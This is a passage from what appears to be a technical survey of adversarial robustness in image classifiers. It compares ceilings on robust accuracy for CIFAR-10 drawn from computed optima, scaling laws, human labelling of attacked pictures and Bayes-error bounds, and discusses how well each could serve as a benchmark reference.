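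It is unclear how much of either part better training could remove. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers must be more complex than ordinary ones, so a model class that is too simple loses accuracy when it becomes robust. If this is right for ResNet-18, no training recipe will bring it to the optimum, and a reference far below 100% could still be close to the best a ResNet-18 can do.

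The classifier that reaches the optimum is also of little use on new pictures. The linear program determines its outputs only inside the perturbation sets of the pictures in the dataset, and elsewhere they can be anything. When no two classes conflict, copying the label of the nearest picture in the dataset is also optimal, because a change of size ε can't bring a picture closer to another class than to its own original. But comparing pixels this way is a poor method for recognising new photographs.

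Even the optimum itself changes with the list. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, Dai and colleagues computed it on the full training set, on part of that set and on the test set. As accuracies, their results are:

| ℓ2 limit | All training pictures | 1,000 training pictures per digit | 1,000 test pictures per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
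| 3.0 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| 3.5 | 74.1% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

The optimum differs by no more than about a point between training and test sets of the same size, so the choice of pictures matters little here. The number of pictures matters more, because the additional pictures in the full training set, which has about 6,000 of each digit, create conflicts that lower the optimum by up to three points. With more pictures, the optimum would presumably fall further, towards the optimum for the true distribution.

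It is hard to say how far the optimum would fall on photographs. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on artificial data drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, where they could calculate the true optimum. With two dimensions, the optimum on a sample was close to the true one. With 100 dimensions, the sample looked much easier to classify than the true distribution, because points drawn from overlapping clouds can still be far apart. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the wide spacing of the training pictures is weak evidence that the classes are equally well separated.

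The theoretical guarantee improves only slowly with more data. Kim and Kwon take the classifier that is optimal for n samples and bound how much worse it does on the true distribution than the best possible classifier. Their result covers attacks with a penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the change, rather than attacks with a hard limit. In d dimensions, with d at least 3, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). If photographs varied in only about 20 independent ways, a version of the bound for such data would apply, and halving it would still take about a million times as many pictures. The real shortfall may be much smaller than the bound, but a computed optimum of 100% on 50,000 pictures doesn't guarantee that a classifier learned from those pictures could come close to 100% on new ones.

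## Ceilings projected from scaling laws, people and label noise

The computed optimum for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is close to 100%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the attack gets about half of the test pictures right. Larger networks already do much better. Researchers have estimated how much further accuracy could rise by extrapolating from training runs, testing people on attacked pictures, and measuring how uncertain the labels are.

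### The record and the ResNet-18

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.71% network that earlier sections call the leader. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then raised its accuracy under attack to 75.28% without further training. They inserted a step before each activation function that replaces a value with its channel's average whenever the two are close. The step removes small variations that an attacker can exploit, and it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. The modified network is the most robust in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench.

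The last 1.57 points are less certain than the rest because, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, the inserted step also hides gradients from the attack. The modified networks remained more robust than the originals against attacks that need no gradients and attacks designed around the step. But the attacks designed around the step lowered accuracy slightly, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

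The table compares these networks with ResNet-18s from the benchmark of Pan and Yao, all under AutoAttack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training with averaged parameters | 50.49% | 26.90% |
| Best network before MeanSparse | 73.71% | 42.67% |
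| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 44.78% |

On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-18 is 31 points below the record, and the one with averaged parameters is 25 points below. If the averaged ResNet-18 were the reference, the record network would score 149. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* also reports a low accuracy, 46.95%, for a PreAct-ResNet-18, so the low baseline is not specific to one laboratory. The averaged ResNet-18 reaches 67% of the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 60% on CIFAR-100, so the same recipe can fall short by different factors on different tasks.

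Part of the gap between 50.49% and 73.71% comes from training data. RobustBench lists a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images at 58.63%, which closes about a third of the gap. Size matters too, since the 73.71% network has 366 million parameters and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a 79-million-parameter network that reached 71.59%, so most of the gain doesn't require the largest network.

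Pan and Yao warn that training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images can make training data harder to distinguish from test data and make robustness look better than it is. The record would still be valid for these 10,000 test images, but the network might do worse on new ones.

### Extrapolating from a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted

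L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E′ the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures, which they measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real pictures:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28), E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, so a second fit converts it to robust accuracy:

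accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

This accuracy refers to a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give results about one point higher than AutoAttack.

The formula predicts well slightly beyond the runs used to fit it. For the 73.71% network, with 500 million training samples and an FID of about 1.65, it gives a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 73.6%. If N and D were infinite but the synthetic images were no better, accuracy would level off at about 84%. If the synthetic images were also perfect (an FID of zero), it would level off at 89.8%, matching the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

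Getting close to that plateau would take far more compute than the study used. Training the 73.71% network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and all 238 training runs together took over 10²². Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. With the published values, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, which would reach just under 89% accuracy.

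The plateau is much less certain than the 73.6%. The line that converts loss to accuracy gives 126% at a loss of zero, so it must bend below the observed losses, and it could already bend above a loss of 0.48. The plateau also exists partly because the formula includes a constant E′. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler power law without such a constant, and it has no plateau above zero loss. For 10²⁵ operations and one of their best sets of synthetic images, the simpler law gives a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), while the two formulas with a constant give 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%).

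The projected plateau is an estimate of how well one recipe would do at unlimited scale. A better architecture or training method could exceed it, so it isn't an upper bound on the optimum. It isn't a lower bound either, unlike a reference accuracy, which is one if the attack misses nothing. The projection also helps little in judging a small reference. The formula gives almost 80% for a network the size of a ResNet-18 with unlimited perfect data, but Bartoldson and colleagues left small networks with large datasets out of the fit because those networks' losses were higher than the formula predicts.

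### Testing people on the attacked pictures

AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of these pictures to three members of their research group and to GPT-4, then showed the three people the originals. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, about 25 percentage points less than for the originals. If they also labelled correctly the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

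AutoAttack targeted the network, so the people's accuracy is not robust accuracy in the sense of acc(h, P), where the attack targets the model being tested. An attack that targeted people might fool them more often. On the other hand, the people misread about a tenth of the originals, which accounts for around three of the 9.5 points they lost.

Human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the projected plateau of 89.8%, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for a real limit near 90%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their other formula with a constant puts the plateau at about 87%. A classifier could also exceed human accuracy by picking up traces of the original picture that people can't see.

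The study is more informative about whether the attack changes the true class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had drawn in features of another animal or object. The rest were too unclear to recognise. So about 7% of the test pictures no longer clearly show their original class after an attack on a very robust network, even at 8/255, a limit researchers chose to keep the class unchanged.

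Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%. A leaderboard that dropped the same 727 pictures for every network would favour this one, because it got all of them wrong and others might have got some right.

Dividing by a reference model's accuracy avoids part of this problem. If the better ResNet-18 also fails on all 727 pictures, removing them raises its accuracy from 50.49% to 54.45%, but the larger network's accuracy is still 1.46 times as high. Invalid pictures can still harm the reference model during training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step PGD attack they used for training could make a horse look like a dog, and the network would then learn to call that picture a horse.

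### Bounds from uncertain labels

Some pictures have no certain label even before an attack. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because of such uncertainty:

β = average over pictures x of [ 1 − max over classes k of p(k | x) ].

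Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so 1 − β is a ceiling under every attack. Zhang and Sun derive a lower ceiling in three steps:

1. Estimate how each class is distributed over the space of possible pictures, by placing a smooth bump on every known picture and adding up the bumps.
2. Spread each class's probability evenly over the perturbation sets, which makes the classes overlap more.
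3. Count as errors all the spread-out probability at points within ε of regions where different classes are most likely, and add the Bayes error everywhere else.

For CIFAR-10, the paper estimates a ceiling of 67.49% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. The best certified accuracy it cites is 62.84%, from 2023. The ceiling assumes that the estimated distributions are accurate and that the perturbation set has the same shape around every image.

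The figure of 67.49% at 2/255 is almost certainly too low to be a ceiling on robust accuracy. The derivation covers every classifier, including those whose robustness nobody has proved, yet the network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a limit four times as large. For the ceiling to be correct, more than 6% of the test images would need to have damaging changes within 2/255 that AutoAttack failed to find when searching within 8/255.

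A small example suggests that the formula goes wrong by in effect applying the attack twice. Class A has one point at 0, class B has one at 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.4. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is always right, so the optimum is 100%. In the second step, A's probability spreads from −0.4 to 0.4 and B's from 0.6 to 1.4. In the third, everything in A's range above 0.2 counts as an error because it is within 0.4 of B's range. That is a quarter of A's probability, and the same happens to B, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

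The simpler ceiling, 1 − β, has a different problem in that networks can exceed it. Zhang and Sun report Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be at most 96.9%, but Bunzel lists an ordinary network with 99.50%. This is probably because such estimates reflect how much people disagree about tiny, blurry pictures, while a network only has to predict the official label.

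*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to a weaker requirement that lets a classifier fail on a small share of the changed versions of each picture. The ceiling rises as that share grows. This ceiling is not comparable with a reference model's accuracy on the worst change an attack can find.

### Why these ceilings cover few attacks

The choice of ceiling makes a large difference to the score of a defence with 40% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255:

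| Accuracy used as the ceiling | Value | Score of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain PGD training | 44.33% | 90 |
| ResNet-18, averaged parameters | 50.49% | 79 |
| Record network | 75.28% | 53 |
| Projected plateau, current synthetic pictures | 84% | 48 |
| Projected plateau, perfect synthetic pictures | 89.8% | 45 |
| People, on pictures that target the 73.71% network | 90.46% | 44 |

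Most of these rows can't be filled in for every attack in a benchmark of 180. The scaling law took 238 training runs for one attack at one strength, and its plateau can't be applied to elastic warps or colour shifts. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training compute at 7,822 operations per parameter per picture. At that rate, 100 passes through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so their compute could have trained over 20,000 small reference networks, whereas MultiRobustBench needed at most 543.

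*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider range of changes, including random noise, masks, image corruptions and shifts of style. Across 36 existing models, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. But the fitted law is logarithmic, so it has no plateau that could serve as a ceiling.

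Human tests also scale badly. Each person in the study made 5,258 judgements, and repeating that for 180 attacks would take nearly a million per person. The test also needs a robust network to attack, because changes that fool a weak network may be too slight to show whether the attack can alter the true class. For a warp, this requires first training a network on the warp, which is how one makes a reference model.

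Zhang and Sun's method requires the perturbation set to have the same shape around every image. ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks roughly meet this requirement, but StAdv and ReColor do not, because the pixel changes they allow depend on the image's content.

Training a reference model requires only an attack fast enough to run at every training step, or a fast approximation of it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 took just under two hours. If every attack took that long, one processor could train all 543 references in about six weeks. For ℓ∞ changes, we can compare the reference model's accuracy with that of a record network and see that it is about 25 points too low. Nobody has trained a network of that size on StAdv warps with hundreds of millions of images, so the shortfall there could be five points or forty.
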